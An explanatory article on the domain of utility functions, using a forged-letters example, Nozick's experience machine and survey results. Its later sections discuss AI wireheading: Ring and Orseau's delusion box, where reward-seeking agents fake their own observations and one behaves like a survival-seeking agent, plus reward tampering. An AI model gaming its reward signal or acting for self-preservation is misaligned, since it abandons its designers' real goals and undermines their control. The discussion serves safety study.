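# What a Person's Utility Ranges Over: Experiences, World States or Their Own Concepts

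## What a utility function can be defined over

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person or other agent prefers. The set of things it assigns numbers to is its domain. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the domain should be. Some define utility over the person's experiences or, for an artificial agent, its reward signals. Others define it over complete physical states of the world, propositions, the concepts the person thinks in, or the computations that the universe runs. The choice matters in practice because two functions with different domains can both fit everything a person has done so far but imply opposite choices when a new option appears.

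### Preferences and expected utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a function u can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if the person can compare any two of the options and the comparisons are transitive. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The function represents the preferences when u(A) ≤ u(B) if and only if the person finds B at least as good as A. At this stage, only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

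Decisions under uncertainty need more than an order, because one act can lead to several outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why the size of the numbers matters when outcomes are uncertain. Rain has probability 0.6. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a dry walk with one 5, and a wet walk 0. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The better choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed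 in 1944 that a person's preferences among lotteries can determine the relative sizes of these gaps. If those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, some utility function represents the person as maximising expected utility, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

The theorem takes the list of outcomes as given, and it holds whether an outcome is a sensation, a fact about somebody else or an arrangement of particles. The statistician Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief, separated states of the world, which the person is uncertain about, from consequences, which the person cares about. An act is then a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defined a consequence as anything that may happen to the person, and suggested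 "states of the person" as another name. But his examples include the well-being of others and the will of God, and it is far from obvious that these happen to the person.

### Mara's letters

Mara has a brother in a distant country. She wants him to be well, and her only news of him comes from his letters. If she does nothing, he is well with probability 0.6. His honest letters are cheerful exactly when he is well. Mara can afford one of two things. She can send help, which raises the probability that he is well to 0.9. Or she can pay someone to intercept his letters and forge cheerful ones in his handwriting, which leaves the probability at 0.6 but makes every letter she receives cheerful.

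One utility function assigns 1 to cheerful letters and 0 to gloomy ones. Another assigns 1 to her brother being well and 0 to his not being well. Because each function takes only the values 0 and 1, the expected utility of an act is the probability of the better outcome.

| Act | Expected utility over letters | Expected utility over his condition |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Send help | 0.9 | 0.9 |
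| Forge letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A utility function over letters ranks forging first, by 1.0 to 0.9. A utility function over his condition ranks helping first, by 0.9 to 0.6, and makes forging no better than doing nothing. Changing the zero or unit of either function would not remove the disagreement, because such changes never alter a ranking by expected utility.

If an act leaves the letters honest, the probability of a cheerful letter equals the probability that he is well, so the two functions agree about every such act. With no forger available, a friend who watched Mara send help for twenty years could not tell from her behaviour which function was hers. Forging the letters is a simple example of what AI researchers call wireheading, which means raising a signal or an estimate of success without bringing about what it was meant to measure.

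Mara may care about both the letters and the brother's condition. Suppose the letters have weight w and his condition has weight 1 − w. Helping still scores 0.9, while forging scores 0.6 + 0.4w, so forging scores higher only if w is above three quarters. Neither of the two original functions can express this trade-off, because it needs a domain that contains both the letters and the brother.

### Histories, world states and models

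Computer scientists have a standard way to represent the information available to someone in Mara's position. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe an agent that takes an action at each step and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and possibly a reward. The agent's observation history is the sequence of its actions and percepts so far. Mara's consists of everything she has sent or arranged and every letter she has read. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, the usual goal is a large sum of rewards over time. Wyeth and Hutter instead assign a utility to the whole history, which allows a wider class of goals.

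A world state, by contrast, is a complete description of the world, including what nobody observes, such as the brother's condition on the days when he did not write. Savage required only a description that leaves out no relevant aspect, and pointed out that relevance depends on how large a world one considers. "The brown egg is rotten" fully describes one state of a world that consists of that egg, but it is true of 2,048 states of a world of twelve eggs, each either rotten or good.

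For Mara, her brother's condition is a latent variable, a quantity in her model of the world that she infers from observations and never senses directly. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a domestic example. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight and silent, so they are probably resting in the kitchen, and Hibbard judges them reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of Hibbard's motives, and the judgement about it comes from a mental model based on past observations.

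Inference of this kind starts from a prior, the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has evidence. In Hibbard's formal setting, the hypotheses are computer programs that produce observations in response to the agent's actions, and one standard prior halves a program's probability with each extra bit of length. Mara's prior is a single number, 0.6. An honest cheerful letter moves her to certainty, but one she knows is forged leaves her at 0.6, because it would have arrived either way. Even if the two letters are identical word for word, she draws different conclusions from them because her history also includes what she did.

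This suggests a repair for utility over letters. Mara can score each whole history by the probability, given that history, that her brother is well. If she helps, there is a 0.9 probability that she gets a letter that makes her certain he is well, and otherwise she gets one that makes her certain he is not. Helping therefore has an expected score of 0.9, while forging always scores 0.6. This ranking matches the one over his condition, even though the function is still defined only over histories. The original function failed because it depended only on the letters, regardless of what Mara had done to produce them. However, the new scores depend on Mara's model and her prior, so if she talked herself into trusting the forged letters, she would score forging at 1.0 again.

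### When "well" may refer to nothing

A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and goals are often defined in terms of that ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

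Something similar can happen to Mara. Suppose she learned medicine from very old books, and by "well" she means that her brother's four humours are in balance. The theory is false, and nobody's humours are in balance in the sense it requires. The figures 0.6 and 0.9 are then probabilities inside her model. Someone who knows the theory is false, and who takes her definition literally, must assign probability 0 to her brother being well, whatever she does. Helping, forging and doing nothing all score 0, so according to the function over his condition there is no reason to send help.

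Hardly anyone would accept this as an account of what Mara wants. She seems to want something real that her books described badly. She could want him to be free of disease, to feel healthy, or to be able to work and look after himself, and her old definition doesn't determine which. A given kind of help might serve one of these and do nothing for the others.

Utility over letters is unaffected by all this, since the letters are as cheerful or gloomy as before. De Blanc notes more generally that an agent's possible percepts stay the same when its ontology changes, so the crisis never arises for a goal stated purely in percepts. He still finds the approach unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about its effects on its surroundings, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

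### Three intuitions that pull apart

Mara's case is difficult because of three intuitions about what people care about, each hard to give up. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) presents them together.

People care about how things are, not only about how they seem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the pictures barely show. Judging by the pictures, the person may well rank that world equal to a peaceful one, even though they would prefer the peaceful one. People can also care about outcomes they never find out about. Someone can hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago went on to live happily, and never learn whether that happened.

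People also care about things in terms of high-level concepts. They want things for their children, their friends, their dogs or a particular wood, and did so long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. If illness is a physical matter, a full list of particle positions would settle whether Mara's brother is ill, but she doesn't think about him in terms of such a list. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) concludes that if outcomes are physical configurations, a utility function over them would have to contain its own detectors for beauty, consciousness and whatever else the person values.

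Some of these concepts may refer to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the actual happiness of ghosts, not just the belief that they are happy. The textbook chapter *Utility* takes a related puzzle from the linguist Paul Elbourne. Hans is convinced that a ghost lives in his attic and wants it to be quiet tonight, though he would much rather have no ghost at all. Given what he believes, his desire makes sense, and it could lead him to sleep downstairs. So an empty concept can guide action, but it is unclear what would count as Hans getting what he wants.

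Any two of these are fairly easy to satisfy together. If a person's concepts always referred to something, the utility function could take as its inputs the real things those concepts pick out. If only appearances mattered, it would make no difference whether the ghosts existed, as long as the person kept believing that they did and that they were happy. And if people cared about particles as such, it would not matter to them if a high-level concept failed to refer. To satisfy all three, a person's utility function has to take as inputs both the actual state of the world and objects that may not be in it. The pointers problem is the question of what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.

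### What is good for a person, what the person wants and what a helper should optimise

The history of the word "utility" makes these matters harder to discuss. Until the early twentieth century, most writers used it to mean a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were sympathetic to the views that only pleasure and pain matter morally and that people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and pain, so they had little reason to separate what is good for people from what motivates them. The chapter *Utility* separates the two and uses the word only for how much an agent wants an outcome. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades maximises utility in this sense if that is what she wants most, regardless of how the choice affects her welfare. The same chapter describes a person in an abusive relationship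 who strongly desires to please her partner. Her utility function accurately represents that desire, but that doesn't mean acting on it is good for her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that each person needs three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened to include sympathy (such as distress at another's suffering), and one for commitments, which may require acting against either kind of self-interest. Mara's relief on reading a cheerful letter is an example of sympathy. If she would pay for her brother's treatment even on condition that she never heard from him again, that looks like commitment.

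If Mara's welfare consists in feeling content, the forged letters might be good for her. They could keep her content for years if she forgot the arrangement, or if somebody else made it without her knowledge. But this doesn't affect what she wants, which is for her brother to be well.

What a helper should optimise is a separate question, and a utility function used to answer it need not describe anyone's desires. If a company's board asks which decisions would best promote shareholder value, *Utility* points out that the relevant function comes from the stipulated goal and may match no individual member's desires. Mara's desires also leave some questions open for someone who offers to help her. The helper may know more medicine than she does and must decide whether to act on her probabilities or on better ones, and her brother may not want the help.

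What a person's utility function ranges over is a question about what the person wants. The answer affects a helper's objective only to the extent that the helper is trying to bring about what the person wants, but then it can determine what the helper does. A helper who tries to give Mara what she wants, and who thinks her utility function ranges over letters, will hire the forger.

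## Utility over a person's experiences and the experience machine

One old explanation of why a cheerful letter matters to Mara is that it makes her feel relieved, and that she ultimately cares only about how her life feels from the inside. On this view, her utility function ranges over possible courses of experience, each consisting of everything she would feel, perceive, remember and seem to do in a lifetime. The best-known argument against this view is in *The Experience Machine*, a short section of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

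### The view that only experiences matter

Let E(w) stand for the whole course of a person's experience if the world state is w. Her utility function ranges over experiences if, for some function f,

U(w) = f(E(w))

If Mara's utility depends only on her experiences, two world states must have the same utility for her whenever her experiences in them are the same from beginning to end. She has to be indifferent between a world where her brother is well and one where he is dead if she experiences both identically.

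Hedonists add that f depends only on pleasure and pain. The chapter *Utility* replaces utility with degree of pleasure in the expected-utility formula, so that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected pleasure. Experientialists, who think that only experiences matter, need not be hedonists. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick compares two lives with the same total happiness, one that gets steadily happier and one that gets steadily less happy. Most people prefer the first. This preference is a problem for a hedonist who only adds up pleasure, but not for experientialists in general, because the order of a person's experiences is part of E(w).

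Some philosophers make a parallel claim about welfare, called a mental-state theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better, but only because of the experiences it brings. In one non-hedonist version, people are well off to the extent that they believe they are getting what they want.

### Nozick's machine

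Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience she wants. She floats in a tank with electrodes on her head, but she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time and can pick them from a large library. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay out to look after them.

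Nozick expects readers to refuse to enter the machine, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Finally, many want contact with something deeper than a world people have made.

Nozick then varies the machine to see what is still missing. A transformation machine would turn the user into any sort of person she wished to be. A result machine would produce in the world any result she would have produced herself. He thinks people would still object to machines living their lives for them.

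Plugging in is also weaker evidence than it seems that a person's utility ranges only over her own experiences. Mara could use the result machine to make her brother well and then spend the rest of her life in the experience machine. Her utility function would still range over his condition as well as her own experiences.

### One machine, two arguments

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compared Nozick's four paragraphs to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in them. Most philosophers have read them as an argument about welfare, which goes roughly like this:

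1. The machine can give a person experiences at least as good as those of any life outside it.
2. If only experiences contribute to welfare, a life in the machine is at least as good for her as any other.
3. Most reasonable people would rather refuse the machine.
4. The best explanation for this is that something besides experience is good for people in itself.
5. So welfare does not depend on experiences alone.

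The fourth step is necessary because what most people want doesn't determine what is good for them. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that although most people value wealth, it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't value it is making a mistake.

The argument about wants is shorter:

1. If a person's utility function ranges over her experiences alone, she never prefers an option that she expects to give her worse experiences, by her own ranking, than another option.
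2. The machine offers her better experiences, by her own ranking, than she expects to have outside.
3. She understands and believes the offer, and still prefers to refuse.
4. So her utility function does not range over her experiences alone.

This second argument needs weaker premises than the first. It doesn't infer what is good for people from what they want, and one person's sincere refusal to plug in is enough, even if her preference is foolish. The conclusion applies only to her, so someone else who would gladly plug in may still have a utility function over experiences. The third premise is the weak point, because her refusal is no use as evidence if she secretly doubts that the machine works or declined from inertia.

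### What people choose

Surveys of ordinary people began to undermine confidence in the welfare argument around 2010. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the thought experiment. A stranger tells the reader that their brain has been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and that they may stay or return to real life.

Each version was read by 24 undergraduates with no training in philosophy. The first gave no details of the reader's real life, the second put the reader in a maximum security prison, and the third made the reader a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that about half wanted to return to real life in the first and third versions, and very few in the second. The results for the first and third versions differed by one student. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to giving up the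 life they have had, whether it is virtual or real.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Some read Nozick's original, while others advised a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. This version reduces the influence of the status quo, since neither option is more familiar to Boris. A slight majority of the students advising Boris recommended the machine.

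In Weijers's version, life in the machine was also far more fun than real life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) therefore changed the Boris case so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online.

Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, looked at relationships. In one version of the thought experiment, the machine supplies enhanced copies of the participant's favourite people. A second version adds that all the participant's family and friends have already entered machines of their own, so the participant would have no contact with them outside either.

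| Survey | People | Situation | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 | Already in the machine, real life not described | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Already in the machine, real life in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Already in the machine, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 | Nozick's original offer | 84% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 77 | Boris, more pleasure in the machine | 45% |
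| Rowland | 81 | Boris, equal pleasure | 90% |
| Weijers, 2019 | 140 | Offer of a machine for one person | 58% |
| Weijers, 2019 | 101 | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 32% |

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less invasive options, including a pill that gives pleasant experiences. They found that 29 percent of participants would accept the machine, while 53 percent would accept the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so they give up much less contact with reality.

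Philosophers refuse to enter the machine more often than most of these groups. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, 77 percent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter, or leaned that way, and 13 percent said they would. It isn't clear that philosophers' judgement is more reliable, because Guido Löhr gave them several versions of the case in 2018 and found them only slightly more consistent than other people.

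In 2021, Inglis ran a study at a Chinese university using a machine that gives constant pure pleasure with no virtual world. Only 5.3 percent of participants thought a future with every sentient being connected to it would be good and worth aiming for. This is awkward for hedonists, but an experientialist who values variety or a sense of achievement could also reject that future.

### Inertia, distrust and duties to others

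Suppose a person gives real life an extra weight k beyond how it feels. The machine offers extra pleasure worth g, and status quo bias adds a bonus s to whichever life she is already living. She refuses to enter the machine if k + s > g, and she leaves a machine she is already in if k > g + s. Status quo bias therefore keeps her in whichever life she already has if k lies between g − s and g + s.

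If people refuse Nozick's machine but would also stay in De Brigard's, that is good evidence that s is above zero, but not that k is zero. The 13 students who chose an undescribed real life did so despite status quo bias. Unless they were curious, or expected reality to be more pleasant, they must have given reality some weight of its own. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains refusals by status quo bias and risk aversion.

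The prison result fits the same model. Rowland points out that someone can value contact with reality and still think a great deal of pleasure outweighs it. Such a person would stay in the machine to avoid prison, and might well recommend the machine to Weijers's Boris. When the two lives are equally pleasant, g is zero, and even a tiny k decides the choice.

Rowland's case can therefore detect even a slight preference for reality, but it cannot measure how much people care. Critics also object that participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that indifferent people would have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality described the choice as making no difference. A second objection, the freebie problem, is harder to answer. Anyone not certain of hedonism has a reason to choose reality, because it takes nothing away from Boris and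 might be good for him.

The freebie problem weakens only the argument about welfare. If someone strictly prefers one of two lives that would feel identical to her, her utility function depends on something besides experience, even if her only motive is doubt about what is good for her. However, Rowland asked participants what would be best for Boris, so their answers are indirect evidence of what they wanted for themselves.

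Distrust of the machine is a problem for both arguments, because someone who expects a malfunction is not comparing the experiences Nozick describes. By Weijers's count, 34 percent of those who refused the original offer gave reasons that conflicted with its terms. Removing them would leave about 44 people who refused and 13 who accepted, so a clear majority would still have refused. But Weijers acknowledges that the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

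Appeals to duties to others, by contrast, are useful evidence about what a person wants, although they are a distraction in an argument about her own welfare. Löhr's philosophers gave answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The person who said this would feel no guilt in the tank, since she wouldn't remember leaving anyone, so her concern seems to be for the husband and son themselves. *Utility* counts moral commitments among the things that a utility function represents.

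Basil Smith, an early critic of De Brigard, similarly argued that people who stay where they are may be attached to particular people and places, which need not be irrational. Weijers's 2019 results give this some support, because acceptance rose by 26 percentage points when the scenario removed family and friends. But removing them also made life outside the machine lonelier, so an experientialist can explain the increase too. An experientialist would find it harder to explain why 58 percent refused the first version, since the machine offered them more pleasure and convincing company.

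The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that nearly everyone values reality above any amount of pleasure. The argument about wants holds up much better, because it requires only that some people believe the offer and refuse it for the sake of something outside their own experience.

### What a person never finds out

Some cases make the same point without a machine. Nozick describes a person who takes pride in artistic work that critics only pretend to admire, whose partner seems faithful but has secret affairs, and whose children secretly detest their parent. The person never finds out. Few people would wish such a life on their own children, however pleasant it felt. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is similar. He has exactly the same experiences as a man whose family loves him and whose colleagues respect him, but only because everyone around him is pretending.

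Nozick argues that the deceived person is pleased because he thinks his partner loves him, and that the thought would not please him if he didn't want it to be true. His pleasure therefore depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. An experientialist may suspect that readers can't help imagining the day he finds out. That is possible, but readers can also ask what they would choose for themselves if they were certain never to find out.

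Derek Parfit gave a different kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which philosophers usually retell as a meeting on a train. Parfit meets a stranger who has a disease that doctors believe is fatal, and he comes to want very much for the stranger to recover. They never meet again. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the conversation, the stranger is cured.

Parfit got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that the stranger's recovery made Parfit's own life go better. He used the case to argue against the theory that fulfilling any of a person's desires is good for that person, and considered a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. The narrower theory would count the businessman's desire for his family's love but not Parfit's wish for the stranger to recover.

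Both desires count as part of what people want. Suppose that at the end of the journey Parfit could either pay for the stranger's treatment or take a pill that would make him believe the stranger was cured. If he pays, he acts on a preference about the stranger. Expected utility theory can handle this choice, because he needs only a probability that the treatment will work and doesn't have to learn later whether it did.

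### The experientialist's replies

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people's preference for reality itself comes from their desire for pleasure, which shapes all their other desires. People tend to suffer when they lose track of the facts, so they learn to value contact with reality. This may well be how the preference arises, but a miser may first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake. Similarly, if a person would still refuse the machine when convinced that it offers more pleasure, her preference now concerns reality rather than pleasure.

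Silverstein could answer that she is still unconsciously seeking pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this unproven but accepts a weaker version, in which dread of plugging in sways people when they choose, much as fear keeps some people from the dentist. Nozick tells readers to ignore a few moments of distress, but they probably cannot. Weijers found that people were about 12 points more willing to accept the machine for a stranger than for themselves, as one would expect if dread played some part.

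An experientialist can also reply that the preference is mistaken, because people want contact with reality but don't benefit from it. This is a serious reply to the argument about welfare, since the stranger on the train shows that a person can want something without benefiting from it. An experientialist can add that the businessman's family wrongs him without making his life worse, and that readers confuse being wronged with being worse off. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a related point about comparing a real life with a life in a machine that feels the same. The real life does more for other people, and readers may be responding to the fact that it is morally better.

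Nozick wouldn't accept this. In 1989 he denied that the machine is bad merely because it leaves a desire unsatisfied, and held that connection with reality is important whether or not people desire it. The experientialist rejects this claim about value, but both sides can accept that people want the connection. Someone might therefore have a reason to put Mara in the machine if they aimed to benefit her, but not if they aimed to give her what she wants.

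### Are virtual objects real?

In describing the machine, Nozick assumes that the things a person encounters in it are unreal. David Chalmers disputes this in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that a virtual tree is a real digital object, a pattern in a computer that affects other patterns and the people who use the system. Physics also describes ordinary objects largely by their structure and effects. In *The psychopathology of everyday metaphysics*, Billon (2023) summarises the view as holding that the world as we know it is almost entirely structural and in that respect resembles a virtual one, and that virtual reality is real enough.

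If Chalmers is right, Nozick's third reason for refusing is much weaker. A digital world is man-made, but so is most of what a city dweller sees. The other two reasons depend on how the machine works. In Nozick's version, the user chooses her experiences in advance and then undergoes them, so she doesn't write the novel even if the novel is a real file. In a virtual world where she makes her own decisions and meets other people, she can write novels and make friends. Nozick thought a machine that everyone shared might be less objectionable, though still objectionable.

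None of this shows that utility ranges only over experiences. Suppose two virtual gardens look and feel the same to a visitor. In one, the computer keeps track of every plant while she is away. In the other, it invents a plausible garden each time she returns. If she prefers the first, she cares about what happens in the computer when she isn't looking. Similarly, if Mara entered a virtual world and found a cheerful brother there, he might be a real digital object, but the brother she left in the distant country would be no better off.

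## Utility over reward signals and observations, and the problem of wireheading

If people resemble the agents that reinforcement learning describes, a person's utility function ranges over the values of a reward signal, perhaps one in the brain. Mara's brother would then matter to her only because news of him changes that signal. This domain is narrower than the whole course of her experience, and its mathematics is much better developed.

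### What a sum of rewards can express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated reinforcement learning's standard view of goals as the reward hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, having a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives, called the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences fit this description in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

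They start from preferences over probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. If those preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, some utility function u over histories represents them, and the reward for a step can simply be the amount by which that step raises u. But calculating such a reward may require a memory of everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, and this needs a fifth axiom. If the same first step t is added to two histories, the gap in utility between them must change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. The utility function then has the form

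u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step.

Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose Mara will write to her brother in spring and in autumn, and wants one letter to be about family and the other about work, in either order. Suppose also that each letter's reward depends only on its season and subject. The two plans that mix subjects have the same combined reward as the two that repeat a subject, because each pair contains one family letter and one work letter for each season. So if the mixed plans both earn the highest possible total, the repetitive plans must too, even though Mara wants them to rank lower.

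*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with this structure to prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. The paper also tests 200 random tasks in each of many variants of a small environment. In nearly every variant, Markov rewards could not express at least one of the tasks. Mara's case is easy to fix, because the autumn reward could depend on the spring letter if there were a record of it.

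Other goals violate the earlier axioms. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible while keeping expected losses under a limit violates independence, because mixing a forbidden gamble with a safe one can bring the expected losses under the limit and reverse the ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no reward function can encode goals that a person finds incomparable. For example, someone who can't rank justice against mercy, and doesn't consider them equal either, can't measure both on a single scale.

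These results concern the form of preferences more than what those preferences are about. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals are preferences over histories of observations, either the agent's own or those of a designer who supplies the reward. Mara's preference about her brother's condition can enter only through what her history implies about him. Even if a sum of rewards reproduced her ranking exactly, she might not want the rewards themselves, which might only record how well things are going by her standards.

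### Utility over whole histories

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that pursues reward in a very general setting. It considers a vast class of computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest value:

V(policy) = Σ γₜ × E(rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the weights γₜ have a finite sum. No computer could run AIXI exactly.

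Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI use a utility function over whole histories, provided the function is continuous. Roughly, this means that a long enough beginning of a history must determine the whole history's utility to any desired accuracy. They show why this is needed with an agent that can collect a reward once, worth 1 − 1/t if it collects at step t. Whichever step the agent plans to collect at, it would do better to wait one more, so no policy is best.

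Some histories also end. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a dangerous one that ends the history half the time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. The usual formula treats an ended history as one that earns no further reward. A general utility function has no such default, so either it must assign utilities to histories that end, or the missing probability must count as ignorance about what the agent would have observed next. For the second case, they use a rule that assumes the worst, though they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

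The first option is the natural one for a person, because people die. Suppose Mara buys life insurance for her brother. A utility function over her histories can favour paying the premiums, because paying makes it likely that he will have enough to live on. But it must assign the same number to a world where the insurer pays after her death and one where it defaults, since her history is identical in both.

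### The delusion box

A utility function over observations causes more immediate trouble when the agent can control what it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this control as a delusion box between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the program transforms it, and the agent receives only the result. They then ask which of four agents would use the box to deceive themselves. All four plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions.

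| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching the goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

Rewards for the first agent lie between 0 and 1, and it can program the box to supply 1 every time. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and m the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Its expected average reward is at least p if it uses the box, and at most pm + (1 − p) if it doesn't, even if it would always receive 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − m), which is about 0.71 if m is 0.6. Ring and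 Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent chooses the box sooner, because its utility depends only on observations and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box could display success in three steps and the real route takes ten, the box is the better choice whenever its chance of working is above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce monotonous observations, because it would make mistakes predicting the real environment.

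The knowledge-seeking agent learns only from observations it could not predict, so it learns nothing more about the world outside the box from a sequence it designed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. This agent's utility function also ranges over histories, so defining utility over histories does not by itself lead to self-deception. Self-deception arises when the utility function scores an observation the agent has manufactured as highly as a genuine one.

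The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to blind itself, because it can use the delusion box to overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact. Ring and Orseau next let the environment alter the agent's code. Once the agent has secured the maximum reward, the only thing it can lose is the program that operates the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

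### Utility computed on a learned model

Hibbard proposes to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h. The model has internal states z, including some that the agent never observes, and the utility of the history is an average over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z, given h and q) × u(h, z)

This generalises the repair to utility over letters, where Mara scored each history by the probability that her brother is well. But Hibbard's agent has to learn its model.

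In Hibbard's test case, the environment has three switches. They normally step through a cycle of seven settings, but at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one switch takes the wrong position. The agent observes two of the switches and earns utility when it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also replace its observations with anything it chooses. Hibbard proves that it will not replace them, because it would then miss the random errors and guess less accurately.

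The proof depends on the randomness. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would have no use for further observations. It would then have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it. Mara's utility function would likewise leave her indifferent to deceiving herself if forgery were free and she had no more decisions to make, because forging scores 0.6, the same as doing nothing.

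The designer also has to specify what the agent should look for in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. To compute this utility, the agent must find something in its model that matches the description of John Smith and something that matches health.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) raises a different objection, that some utility functions over states directly assign high utility to self-delusion. For example, a function could give a high score to any state in which the agent's sensors display something pleasant. An agent that is unsure of its own utility function may also alter the evidence about it to favor a function that is easier to satisfy.

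Model-based utility can fail if the model is wrong. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that bad models cause simpler disasters first. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot themselves. This is a good answer for gross errors but not for flattering ones. If Mara persuaded herself that the forged letters were genuine, the rest of her life could still go well.

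### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

Mara could have cheerful letters forged, which would corrupt the information she uses to judge success, or she could take a pill that made gloomy letters just as welcome, which would change the standard she applies to that information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses both possibilities for artificial agents. It calls the first tampering with the inputs to the reward function, and the second tampering with the reward function itself.

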